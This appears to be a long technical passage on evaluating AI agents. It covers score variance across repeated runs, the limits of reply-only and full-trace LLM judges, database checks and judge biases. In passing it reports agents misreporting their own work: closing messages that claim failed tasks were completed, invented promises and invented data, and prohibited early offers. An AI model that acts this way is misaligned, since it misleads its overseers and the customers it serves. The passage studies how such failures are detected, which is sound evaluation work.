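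The difference between the published pass@5 and pass^5 figures is the share of tasks with mixed results in five attempts, which allows a closer check. If a task's success rate is p and v = p(1 − p), the chance of a mixed result is 5v(1 − v). Since v can't exceed 0.25, the average v must be between 20% and 27% of the share of tasks with mixed results. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, this predicts a standard deviation between 1.2 and 1.4 points, and the observed value was 1.5. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, it predicts 1.0 to 1.2, and the observed value was 1.1. The spread is therefore about what independent attempts would produce. Early divergence helps explain why a task's success rate can lie between 0 and 1, but it adds no variance to the score beyond what those rates imply.

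A standard deviation of 1.4 points makes small leads unreliable. The difference between two single-run scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 2.0 points, so two identical agents would finish at least 2 points apart about a third of the time.

A common way to estimate the noise in a benchmark score assumes that every run has the same chance of success. This overstates the noise because it counts differences in difficulty between tasks as chance. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports results for a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks four times in each of two sessions. It solved 83 tasks in none of the eight runs, 10 in all eight, and 35 in some but not all. Assuming an equal chance of success gave a standard deviation of 1.75 percentage points for one session's score, while using only the variation within tasks gave 1.01. The agent succeeded in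 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in the other, a difference of about 1.2 points, which is consistent with the lower estimate.

A stable total can hide many changes in individual tasks. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested agents on 555 multi-turn customer-service and sales tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 480 tasks in each of the second and third rounds, but between those rounds 15 tasks changed from success to failure and 15 from failure to success.

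The formula may fail on this same benchmark. With 30 changes between rounds, the totals of two rounds should typically differ by about 1 point, but Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83.6% in the first round and 86.5% in each of the next two. With only three rounds, this 2.9-point gap could be luck. Something could also have affected many tasks at once, such as a change at the model's provider. In that case, the runs were not independent and the formula understates the variance.

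Scores on small groups of tasks vary much more than the overall score. *WatchPoint* (2026) describes two tests of the same web-development agent at temperature 0, in which 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between success and failure. The formula then gives a standard deviation of about 0.8 points for the full set, but more than 5 points for a typical project of 20 tasks. In a similar pair of tests with another model, one project's score fell from 60% to 25%. A developer who saw only that project's scores might conclude that the agent had become much worse.

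### Longer tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues infer that longer runs will amplify variance because an early difference has more steps over which to grow, but they did not test this by comparing short and long tasks. They also excluded scaffolds that summarise earlier parts of the conversation to save space, although many deployed agents use them. Summarising could add variation if it omits a customer's delivery date in one run and keeps it in another. It could also reduce variation by removing a harmless difference in wording between two runs.

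Longer tasks do not always increase the variance of a score, even if the traces differ more. Suppose a task requires 12 independent steps to succeed. If each step has a 99% chance of success, the agent completes the task 89% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task 54% of the time, close to the 50% at which a task adds the most variance. At 80% per step, it completes the task 7% of the time. Making tasks longer can therefore make a good agent's score less stable, while a weak agent's score falls close to zero and varies little.

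In *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), almost no runs succeed, but partial credit varies widely. The benchmark has 106 office tasks across 23 business applications, which the agent operates through a web browser, usually for more than 100 steps. Every model completed less than 4% of the tasks, so the share completed could vary little. But on three attempts at a task that involved processing an expense claim in three applications, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70 on the same task, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time. On another task, Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores ranged from 0 to 0.68.

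Shi and colleagues reset the applications to the same state before every run, so differences in the starting data can't explain these results. They attribute the results to the agent's decisions, such as which application to open first and whether to retry a failed operation. An agent that spends 50 steps on an unhelpful approach may have too few steps left to recover. Shi and colleagues chose these tasks to illustrate large variation, and the typical effect was smaller. Across four models, the best of three attempts scored about 8 points higher on average than a single attempt.

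In one failed run, a small mistake caused several checks to fail. Claude Opus 4.6 had to enter a company called Arcturus Digital as a customer in an accounting program. It also filled in the first and last name of the company's contact, Elena Vasquez, and the program created her as an individual customer instead. The agent attached two invoices and a payment to that record. It then opened a report in which "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" had the expected balance of $55,000, and concluded that the work was complete. The check for the customer record was worth 1 of 33 points, but the agent lost 10 because later checks looked for invoices and payments under the company's name. Since one mistake can cause several checks to fail, multiplying separate probabilities gives only a rough estimate of how often an agent will complete a long task.

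### Multi-turn conversations

When a user reveals a request over several messages, the agent can also make a wrong assumption before it has all the facts. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) with 15 models that are now old, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They split each of 600 instructions, for tasks such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems, into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds one fact per message.

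Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each format, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user in the split version. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues calculated the model's aptitude (its 90th-percentile score) and its unreliability (the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores). Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average but raised unreliability by 112%, to about 50 points. When models received all the pieces in one message, they averaged 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. In the split conversations, models often proposed a full answer too early and then kept relying on it after new facts contradicted it.

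The average of 50 points means that many instructions had mixed results, not that a typical bad answer was half as good as a typical good one. Four of the six kinds of task allowed only a score of 0 or 100, so an instruction that the model solved in half of its conversations counts as 100 points of unreliability.

Lowering the temperature reduced unreliability much less in conversation than with a single message. GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions fell from 17.8 points at temperature 1 to 2.8 at temperature 0. In the split conversations, it was still about 30 points even when both the model and the simulated user ran at temperature 0. Some of the variation came from the simulated user. When GPT-4o-mini was tested at temperature 1, lowering only the user's temperature from 1 to 0 reduced unreliability from 50 to 39 points.

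Newer evidence on conversation is less direct. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) tests how well models imitate particular users in surveys, chats, websites and apps. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna repeated the tasks three times. Agreement between repeats, measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance, with 1 being perfect agreement), was about 0.46 for chats and 0.63 to 0.75 for websites and apps. This fits the idea that conversation makes results less repeatable, but differences between the tasks could also explain the gap.

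### Current agents

The latest agents can produce highly repeatable results on tasks they have nearly mastered. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 desktop computer tasks. It averaged 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. An agent would show about the same variation if it solved three of the tasks half the time and its results on the other 47 never changed.

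Harder tasks give much less consistent results. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) gave seven models five attempts at each of 100 coding tasks chosen to be difficult for current models. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, but on all five attempts for only 9. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit at least once on 36 tasks, and on all five attempts for 15. Their average scores, which include partial credit, were 67.3% and 63.7%, too close to show which model is better. A developer who can test several attempts and keep the best might therefore prefer Claude Opus 5.5, while one who gets a single attempt might prefer GPT-6 Astra.

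In the same study, Claude Fable 5.1 varied the most within tasks, with a typical standard deviation of 16.9 points, but had the most stable overall score, with a 95% interval of ±0.4 points for repeated runs. Averaging over 100 tasks explains part of this stability. With partial credit, each task's score variance replaces p(1 − p) in the formula, which then gives an interval of about ±1.5 points. The reported interval is much narrower, probably because the overall scores of the five runs happened to be close together.

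*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., 2026) tested agents as employees in simulated organisations, with language models playing their colleagues. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest reasoning effort, solved 68.2% of tasks on a single attempt. Of the 94 tasks with three scored runs, it solved 84.0% at least once but only 50.0% every time, so 34.0% had mixed results. If p is the agent's chance of solving a given task, the average p(1 − p) over three attempts is exactly a third of that mixed share. A single-run score on these 94 tasks would therefore have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points.

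Little of this inconsistency comes from the judge, which gave the same verdict every time on 98.1% of the runs it graded three times. Some may come from the simulated colleagues, whose replies also vary. The choice of tasks probably adds to it too, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four strong models had failed, which excludes many that an agent would solve every time.

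In one task, the agent manages a television schedule and has to move an advertiser's programme. It must not offer a new slot until the sales manager agrees. GPT-6.2 Astra did everything correctly in one run but offered the slot too early in the other two, and in one of those it later tried to withdraw the offer. In 16 of the 32 tasks with mixed results, the agent did something the task prohibited in at least one failed run. For such tasks, pass^3 is more informative than pass@3, because a correct second attempt would not undo an offer the advertiser had already received.

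## What a judge misses when it sees only the final reply

The simplest way to automate scoring is to show a language model the user's request and the agent's final reply, and ask whether the agent handled the request well. For the broken kettle, the judge would read the customer's complaint and a message saying that $40 is on its way to the original card. The prompt is short, so each verdict costs little, and the developer doesn't need a database or a complete trace.

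Suppose the agent issued that refund without reading the policy. The kettle was within the 30 days anyway, so the amount is right and the reply is word for word the same as in a correct run. The judge receives identical input for both runs, so it cannot tell them apart, however capable the model is.

The reply can also be wrong about what happened. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 runs from τ²-bench. The agent's closing message said that it had completed the customer's request in 45% of the failed airline runs and 48% of the failed retail runs, but only 3% of the failed telecoms runs. A judge that reads only such a message has little reason to fail the run. Advani sorted the messages by key phrases, such as "successfully", and a manual check of 200 failed runs agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

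### Inserting faults into correct runs

Measuring what a judge misses requires runs with known faults. Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* (2026) creates them using a simulated refund desk. The agent has seven tools and a written procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, refund the authorised amount or escalate the case, and reply. The payment tool will issue a refund even if the agent never checked eligibility, so skipping a step does not cause an error.

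A fixed script produced 100 runs that followed the procedure perfectly. Mohammadi then produced 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six faults, by changing one step of a correct run and replaying it so that the tools responded to the change. The program that inserted each fault also recorded its type and position, so every run had an exact label without human annotation.

The judge was Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, at temperature 0. In one configuration it read only the request and the reply. In another it read every step, with an instruction to check each one against the procedure. The table gives the share of runs that each judge flagged as faulty:

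| Inserted fault | Does the reply change? | Reply-only judge | Step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order twice instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | No | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% | 100% |
| Stops before resolving the case | Yes | 100% | 96% |
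| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 18% |
| None (100 correct runs) | – | 33% | 0% |

For the first four faults, the reply-only judge received the same input from the faulty run as from the matching correct run, so it could flag the faulty runs only by flagging the correct ones too. Its apparent success in catching three quarters of the unauthorised refunds therefore doesn't show that it can detect them.

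The judge flagged runs with some faults more often than others because the faults occurred in different kinds of case. Among correct runs, it flagged 13 of 17 that ended in a full refund and 10 of 17 in which the shop deducted a restocking fee, but none of the 50 in which the agent escalated because the item was non-refundable, the deadline had passed or the order belonged to someone else. The two faults with rates above 70% can occur only in runs that end in a refund. The judge raised these false alarms even though its prompt stated that unseen steps were not evidence of a fault.

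The rates also changed with the software. When Mohammadi repeated the test with a newer version of the program that runs the model, the reply-only judge flagged the same four faults only 20% to 26% of the time, and it flagged 23 of the 100 correct runs. A developer comparing the two tests might conclude that the judge had become much worse at finding the faults, although it could not detect them in either one.

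### Paired discrimination

The share of faulty runs that a judge flags is its recall. Recall includes runs that the judge would have flagged even without the fault. To remove them, Mohammadi compares each faulty run with the correct run it came from. Let J(τ) be 1 if the judge flags a faulty run τ and 0 if it doesn't, and let τ₀ be the correct original. Over n pairs, the judge's paired discrimination is

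Δ = (1/n) Σ [J(τ) − J(τ₀)]

Δ is 1 for a judge that flags every faulty run and no correct one, and 0 for a judge that flags faulty and correct runs at the same rate.

When the agent stopped before resolving the case, the reply-only judge flagged all 50 faulty runs and 17 of their 50 originals, so

Δ = (50 − 17) / 50 = 0.66

When the agent looked up the order twice, the judge flagged 17 faulty runs and the same 17 originals, which gives a Δ of 0. This would hold for any model, because a judge that sees only the request and the reply is equally likely to flag two runs in which both are identical.

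Across all six faults, the reply-only judge had a recall of 61% but a Δ of 0.16, compared with 86% and 0.83 for the step-checking judge. Mohammadi also tried a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, as a step checker. It flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every correct one, so its recall was 99% but its Δ was about −0.01.

Reporting recall separately for serious faults does not solve the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing escalation, and 45% of those that did not change the outcome. After pairing, these figures fell to 0.39 and 0.05, and all of the remainder came from the two faults that change the reply.

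### What the step-checking judge still missed

Showing the judge every step helped, but less than also telling it to check each one. In a further test, Qwen2.5-14B read the full trace but was told to judge only the reply. Its Δ on the four faults that leave the reply unchanged was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when it was told to check each step. It flagged every refund that the agent made without a check or for the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order twice. When the model was told to check the steps but couldn't see them, it couldn't usefully distinguish runs with these faults from runs without them.

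Even with the full trace and the instruction to check it, the judge missed 41 of the 50 invented promises. Mohammadi had drawn these from four fixed sentences. The judge flagged an invented €10 voucher all 8 times it appeared, but flagged the other three sentences only once in 42 runs. One reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although the trace contained no subscription. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and gave its verdict a confidence of 0.92. In at least 11 of the misses, the judge mentioned the invented content in its explanation and accepted it. Four sentences are too few to estimate how often a judge would miss other promises, but the results show that a judge can have the evidence it needs and still not compare the reply with it.

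Taking the majority of three verdicts did not improve the judge's accuracy. Mohammadi sampled the three verdicts for each run at temperature 0.7, which raised the time per run from about 10 seconds to 30. Recall was 84% instead of 86%, and there was one false alarm instead of none. The majority vote missed 42 invented promises. In 32 of those runs, none of the three verdicts flagged the promise, so no voting rule could have caught it.

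### When few runs are faulty

Three quarters of the runs in this test were faulty. If a deployed agent makes far fewer mistakes, most of a judge's flags can be wrong. Suppose 5% of 1,000 runs are faulty, with the same mix of faults as in the test. The reply-only judge flags 61.3% of the 50 faulty runs, or about 31, and 33% of the 950 correct runs, or about 314. The share of its flags that are correct is

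(0.05 × 0.613) / (0.05 × 0.613 + 0.95 × 0.33) ≈ 0.09

Someone who reads all 345 flagged runs would find 31 faulty ones, compared with an expected 17 in 345 runs chosen at random. The judge would miss another 19 faulty runs.

The step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, so at its observed rates every flag would be correct. But 100 runs are too few to establish this. The 95% interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%, and if the true rate were that high, only 55% of its flags would be correct. If it raised no false alarms on 1,000 correct runs, the upper limit would be about 0.4%, and at least 92% of its flags would be correct.

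These numbers come from two small models and one simple refund desk, with a single artificial fault in each faulty run. Mohammadi also used Qwen2.5-14B as the agent in 60 runs. Automatic checks found 13 bad runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, and 18 of the 47 runs that passed the checks. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47. In the seven bad runs it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded like a resolution.

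The gap between the flag rates for bad and passing runs was 46 points for the reply-only judge and 38 for the step-checking judge. Thirteen bad runs are too few to rank the judges, and the checks could not detect two of the six faults. Still, the step-checking judge's large lead on inserted faults may not carry over to an agent's own mistakes, which may also show up in the reply more often than inserted faults do. In all 20 replies that reported a refund, the model gave the amount it had actually refunded, whereas the inserted faults left the authorised amount in the reply.

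### Missed defects in a commercial ordering agent

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. The agent was already in commercial use, but a program generated the test conversations, which had five to nine customer turns. An LLM judge scored each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could note a suspected bug. A separate automatic gate passed or failed the conversation. Human reviewers read the messages and tool calls to find what the judge and gate had missed.

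In one batch, the reviewers identified nine recurring problems, and the automated system had caught two of them. In another batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, but the gate had failed none of the conversations. The "one in five" in the title is a pooled estimate of about 18% across batches. It is very rough, since two out of nine is compatible with a true rate between 6% and 55%.

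The system did best on defects visible in a single message, such as an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language. It did worst on defects that depend on several turns, such as when the agent added items to the cart that the customer had not ordered, or failed to place an order after the customer confirmed it. In one test, the customer asks for the price of a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine, and then tells the agent to confirm the order. To check the agent's response, a judge has to connect that confirmation to an offer made three turns earlier.

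However, the low capture rate does not measure what the judge could detect, because the gate never used the judge's scores. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, all of which the gate passed, the judge wrote a suspected-bug note for 125, and 114 of these notes described a problem with the cart or the order confirmation. The rubric had no category for such problems, so the judge scored 113 of them under brand voice.

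Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the defects but the surrounding software discarded its notes. That is probably true for many of the defects, but they did not report how many of the notes were correct. A judge that writes a note for 57% of conversations could be raising many false alarms, as Mohammadi's reply-only judge did. The human reviews were also incomplete. Two people who independently read 80 conversations marked 15 and 9 as defective, with only 8 in common.

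Zhang and colleagues suggest adding rubric categories for cart state, order confirmation and safety, letting the gate act on them, and showing the judge the cart before and after each turn. They had not yet tested these changes.

### Checking the final database

A developer can avoid relying on the agent's account of its work by checking the database after the run. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) does this with code. When a conversation ends, the code compares the agent's database with the one that the designers' reference solution produces, and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer asked for. A run scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

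In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for cheaper versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64" and the only change in the database is the return of the bottle.

Like other test code, this check is fast, cheap to run and reproducible. It also accepts any path to the correct result. In the kettle example, it passes any run that ends with the database showing one $40 refund to the original card.

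In Mohammadi's 400 runs, a check of the final state would flag all 125 faulty runs that ended in a wrong refund or a missing escalation, and none of the correct runs. The reply-only judge flagged more faulty runs (184), but it also flagged a third of the correct ones.

### What a database check misses

The same check would pass the other 175 faulty runs. In 125 of them the agent broke the procedure but reached the right outcome, and in 50 it made an invented promise. A customer who waits at home for a courier that nobody booked has a real complaint, even though the refund in the database is correct. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that passing may be necessary but not sufficient, since an agent could process a return without asking the customer to confirm it. Cao and colleagues later found many such violations among τ-bench's successful runs.

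An agent can also pass by doing nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. In some of these tasks, the user asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the database should end up unchanged. A designer can prevent this by also requiring the agent to explain the refusal. For the 507 tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), reviewers verified that the grader rejected agents that did nothing, as well as wrong, missing or extra changes.

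A database check can also make the opposite error and fail a good solution, because it accepts any path but only the final states its designers listed. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. Yao and colleagues had tried to prevent such cases by writing tasks with only one correct outcome. They ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and reviewed those with low success rates, but a stronger agent may find solutions that GPT-4 Turbo never tried. Zhu and colleagues recommend listing every final state a successful agent could reach and checking unrelated parts of the database for unwanted changes.

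Errors of both kinds are common in practice. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 runs from four families of tool-use benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them, or 18.5%. Some of these benchmarks score runs with code and others with LLM judges, so database checks account for only part of these disagreements.

A database check also requires someone to work out the correct result in advance. The designer of a simulated customer can do this, but nobody has done it for a real customer who contacts the shop. Code can still enforce general limits, such as capping refunds at the purchase price. Beyond those limits, the shop needs a person or a judge to decide whether the agent did the right thing.

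Vaghasiya and colleagues propose combining the methods. In their benchmark, Tool-Veritas, code tests specific conditions after each turn instead of comparing the whole database. An LLM judge then assesses qualities such as the reply's clarity, but it cannot overturn a failed condition. The combined verdicts agreed with experts on 95.5% of runs. *τ²-Bench* also checks the database separately from what the agent told the user and which actions it took.

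Code can check the steps as well as the result, and can be more dependable than a judge where a rule is exact. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), an LLM judge with the full transcript missed 12 of 27 safety violations that a grader with coded rules had caught. At Mohammadi's refund desk, eight coded rules caught every instance of four faults, with no false alarms on the scripted runs. The same rules missed all the invented promises and all the runs in which the agent looked up the order twice.

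Mohammadi then added a ninth rule that required the exact sequence of steps in the script. It caught every double lookup, but when a language model drove the agent, it also flagged 27 of the 47 runs that had passed the other checks. In 25 of these, the agent had escalated the case more than once, which may be harmless. A looser version that allowed extra steps still flagged the 17 runs in which the agent had escalated without checking eligibility.

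## What goes wrong when one judge call reads the whole trace

A judge that reads only the final reply cannot detect a skipped policy check. Putting the whole trace into the judge's prompt worked well for procedural faults at Mohammadi's refund desk, but those runs lasted only a few steps. Longer traces may not fit into one prompt, and even when they do, the judge may miss the step that decided the outcome.

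### Why traces grow so fast

Many tracing tools store the model's full input, including the conversation so far, in each model-call span. The first message of a 50-step run can therefore appear in the trace 50 times. If each step adds c tokens and each span stores the history up to that point, a run of n steps produces

c + 2c + … + nc = c · n(n + 1) / 2

tokens of trace. With 2,000 tokens per step, 50 steps leave a history of 100,000 tokens but a trace of 2.55 million. A run of 100 steps has a history of 200,000 tokens and a trace of 10.1 million.

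Some traces in TRAIL are too long for a single GPT-4.1 prompt, which can hold about 1 million tokens. Deshpande and colleagues took most of the traces from GAIA, a set of research questions that require web searches, and the rest from SWE-bench. By GPT-4.1's token count, the research traces averaged 287,000 tokens, and the longest had 7.5 million. The coding traces averaged 617,000.

Software can remove the repetition before judging. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, kept each agent's instructions and new messages and dropped the duplicated history. In the 50-step example, this would shrink the trace from 2.55 million tokens to 100,000. This loses nothing if the scaffold only adds to the conversation. But if the scaffold summarises or deletes old messages, the repeated copies differ, and they are the only record of what the model could read at each step. Without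 them, a judge might blame the support agent for ignoring a delivery date that the scaffold had already deleted.

### What a shortened trace leaves out

A prompt is a single piece of text, so software has to turn the tree of spans into a list. Suppose the support agent starts two sub-agents at once, one to look up the kettle order and the other to check whether the customer has had a refund before. In a list sorted by time, their messages are mixed together. If the list omits the parent IDs, the judge may not be able to tell which sub-agent received which instructions. If one of them then returns the toaster order, the judge can't tell whether that sub-agent ignored the order number or never received it.

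If the list is still too long, the developer can cut it or have a model summarise it. Cutting may remove the policy lookup, and the judge may fail a correct run because the agent seems never to have read the policy. A summary such as "the agent looked up the order" would fit both the search that found the kettle and the one that found the toaster.

Jia and colleagues tested how much a judge benefits from knowing the agent's structure. They ran TRAIL's single-call judge on 59 research traces with 281 labelled errors, with and without a description of how the manager agent and the search agent work together. With the description, the judge found about as many errors (154, versus 151 without it) but placed more of them in the right span (138, versus 87). *CodeTracer* (2026) reports a similar benefit for coding agents when software arranges the run as a tree that the judge can navigate. Even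 then, three models scored only 46% to 48% at identifying the steps behind a failure, measured by F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms.

### TRAIL in 2025

Deshpande and colleagues gave each judge a raw trace and asked it to list every error, with the span where it occurred and one of more than 20 categories, such as a formatting error or needlessly repeated tool calls. Four annotators with software engineering experience had labelled 841 errors in the 148 traces, taking 30 to 40 minutes per trace. The researchers had added constraints to the agent's prompt for the coding traces, such as limits on output length, to provoke more errors.

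The strictest measure is joint accuracy, which counts a reported error as correct only if both the span and the category match a label. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 18.3% on the research traces and 5.0% on the coding traces. Three of the eight models could not process the coding traces. Judges located errors less accurately in longer traces, with a correlation of −0.38 between length and accuracy. Longer traces may also contain harder errors, so this correlation does not isolate the effect of length.

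A judge can recognise that a run went badly without finding the errors. The annotators also gave each trace an overall rating. On the research traces, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall ratings correlated with theirs at 0.74, the highest of any model, but its joint accuracy was 4.7%.

Some of the labels are also inconsistent. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym et al., 2026) describes a run in which the agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with invalid arguments. The annotators assigned the error to the tool's span in two steps and to the model's span in the next two. A judge that consistently blamed the model would get credit for only half of these steps.

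### Newer models, same prompt

Madvil and colleagues, who work at the evaluation company Deepchecks, repeated the single-call test with three newer models. They also had GPT-5.4 assess the same traces span by span, with further calls that assessed each agent's work as a whole:

| Judge | Joint accuracy, research | Joint accuracy, coding | Traces too long, research | Traces too long, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
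| GPT-5.4, one call | 14.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 22.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one call | 10.6% | 0.0% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one call | 8.7% | 0.3% | 6.0% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4, separate calls | 61.6% | 63.8% | 0% | 0% |

When judging with a single call, none of the newer models beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's 2025 scores. Splitting the work raised GPT-5.4's joint accuracy to over 60% on both sets. Madvil and colleagues conclude that the method limits the judge's performance more than the model does.

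The gain is probably real, but its size depends on the measure. Madvil and colleagues define joint accuracy as the share of reported errors that match a label, so errors that the judge misses do not lower it. F1 for the error categories, which counts missed errors but ignores location, rose much less, from 0.43 to 0.55 on the research traces and from 0.50 to 0.70 on the coding traces. With a single call, GPT-5.4 could therefore often name the kinds of error in a trace, but it usually assigned them to the wrong span.

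Its location accuracy with one call was 29% on the research traces and 7% on the coding traces. Annotators found errors in 575 of TRAIL's 1,987 spans, so a judge that picked spans at random would be right about 29% of the time overall. The 7% result suggests the judge was making a systematic mistake, such as naming a neighbouring span or miscopying the 16-character span IDs. The single-call judges also received the entire trace, so the test does not show how much of the benefit came from splitting the work and how much from removing repeated text.

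A single call can work well under other conditions. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a Linux desktop with mouse and keyboard. It divided 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, such as creating a spreadsheet and then adding a chart to it, and annotators labelled every step of one run per task. The judge received the whole run in one prompt, with a screenshot for each step. As the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the annotators 94.1% of the time on whether the agent had completed a subgoal, while a second person agreed with them 95.6% of the time.

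The OSWorld-Pro runs averaged 55 steps, but each step appeared only once, so the prompt averaged about 145,000 tokens. A single agent did all the work, and the judge checked a list of specific subgoals in order, whereas the judge in TRAIL had to search for errors of any kind. The good result on OSWorld-Pro suggests that repetition and a vague task cause much of the trouble, although the newer model may also have helped.

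Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol was much worse than people at recognising when a subgoal was impossible, for instance because a menu option did not exist. Its F1 for this was 62%, against 92% for the second person. It judged the subgoal impossible in 5.1% of steps, compared with 15.3% for the annotators. Such a judge may attribute environment faults to the agent.

### Biases in judging traces

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) names three biases that could affect judges of traces. A judge may prefer the longer of two runs even if the extra steps add nothing. It may also miss a call to a tool that does not exist, or a wrong argument, such as a refund of $400 instead of $40. KC's software tests for these biases by damaging a correct trace in one of nine ways and asking the judge to choose between the original and the damaged version. It presents each pair in both orders, because judges can also favour whichever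 version comes first.

KC reports measurements only for written answers, with one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the judge. The judge preferred an answer padded with repeated sentences in 3 of 40 comparisons in English and 10 of 40 in Hindi. A judge could plausibly prefer longer runs too, but these figures do not measure how often this happens when a judge scores traces.

There is better evidence that a judge's errors depend on which agent it scores. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) analysed web-browsing runs with expert labels and found that, on the same task, judges wrongly passed more of the failed runs from strong agents than from weak ones. A GPT-4o judge passed between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed runs, depending on the agent. If two agents each failed 40 of 100 tasks, at those rates one would get about 7 undeserved passes and the other about 2, so their scores would differ by about 5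 points even though they performed equally well.

A second pattern partly offsets this. Judges were also more likely to pass a failed run when other agents had solved the task, perhaps because such runs come close to a solution. Weak agents fail more of these tasks, which raises the share of their failures that a judge passes. So a developer can't assume the bias always favours the stronger agent.

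### Dividing the work between calls

One alternative is to judge each step separately. In *Counsel* (2026), the judge receives what the agent had read at that step and what it then wrote, but no later spans and no verdicts on earlier ones. This matches live monitoring, where a judge has to decide before the run continues.

Repeating the history in every call also makes the judge's total input grow with the square of the number of steps. For the 50-step run, the input would be as follows, leaving out the judge's own instructions:

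| Design | Calls | Total input |
|---|---|---|
| One call, repeated history removed | 1 | 100,000 tokens |
| One call for each of six criteria | 6 | 600,000 tokens |
| One call per step, showing only that step | 50 | 100,000 tokens |
| One call per step, showing the history so far | 50 | 2.55 million tokens |

Showing the judge only the current step is cheap, but it hides mistakes such as the toaster refund, which look reasonable on their own. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, which would reduce the cost of repeating the history.

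Step-by-step judging can also miss problems that develop over several steps. In one of Madvil and colleagues' examples, an agent had to find two airflow figures in a YouTube video, failed, and invented them. The judge calls for individual spans detected the invented figures and a badly formatted tool call, but missed the poor search results and the agent's failure to change its approach after repeated errors. The calls that assessed the agent as a whole detected those two problems but missed the formatting error. The judge also rightly gave the final model call a low score, 2 out of 5, but wrote in its explanation that the invented figures were correct.

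Jia and colleagues instead gave each criterion its own judge. One checks whether the agent chose suitable tools, another whether it used them correctly, and others assess the plan, how closely the agent followed it, the logic of each step and the efficiency of the run. All used Claude Sonnet 4. Together they found 267 of the 281 labelled errors (95%) and located 241 (86%). The single-call judge found 154 (55%) and located 138 (49%). The gain was largest for minor errors, of which the separate judges found 81% and the single-call judges at most 30%.

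Some of this gain comes from using several judges, because an error counts as found if any of them mentions it. The custom part of the judges' prompts also contained one or two labelled examples. People decided whether each judge had found the error. When an automated checker decided instead, the share of errors counted as found by the tool-use judge fell from 96.9% to 78.6%.

The published figures also give little information about how often the judges criticise a correct step. Jia and colleagues report a precision of 37% to 88%, depending on the criterion. This does not mean that 12% to 63% of a judge's flags were false alarms, because the figures are consistent only if they cover the 281 labelled errors and nothing else. For example, the plan-quality judge found 10 of the 14 errors assigned to it and another 17 assigned only to other judges. Its precision is therefore 10/27, or 37%, although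 all 27 were labelled errors.

Wang and colleagues first asked the judge separately about every combination of step and subgoal. An average run needed about 500 calls just to establish which subgoal each step was working toward. Next they tried one call per step, with a record of the subgoals that earlier steps had targeted. They found that the judge was mostly reusing information from earlier calls, so they combined everything into a single prompt. They do not report whether this changed the accuracy.

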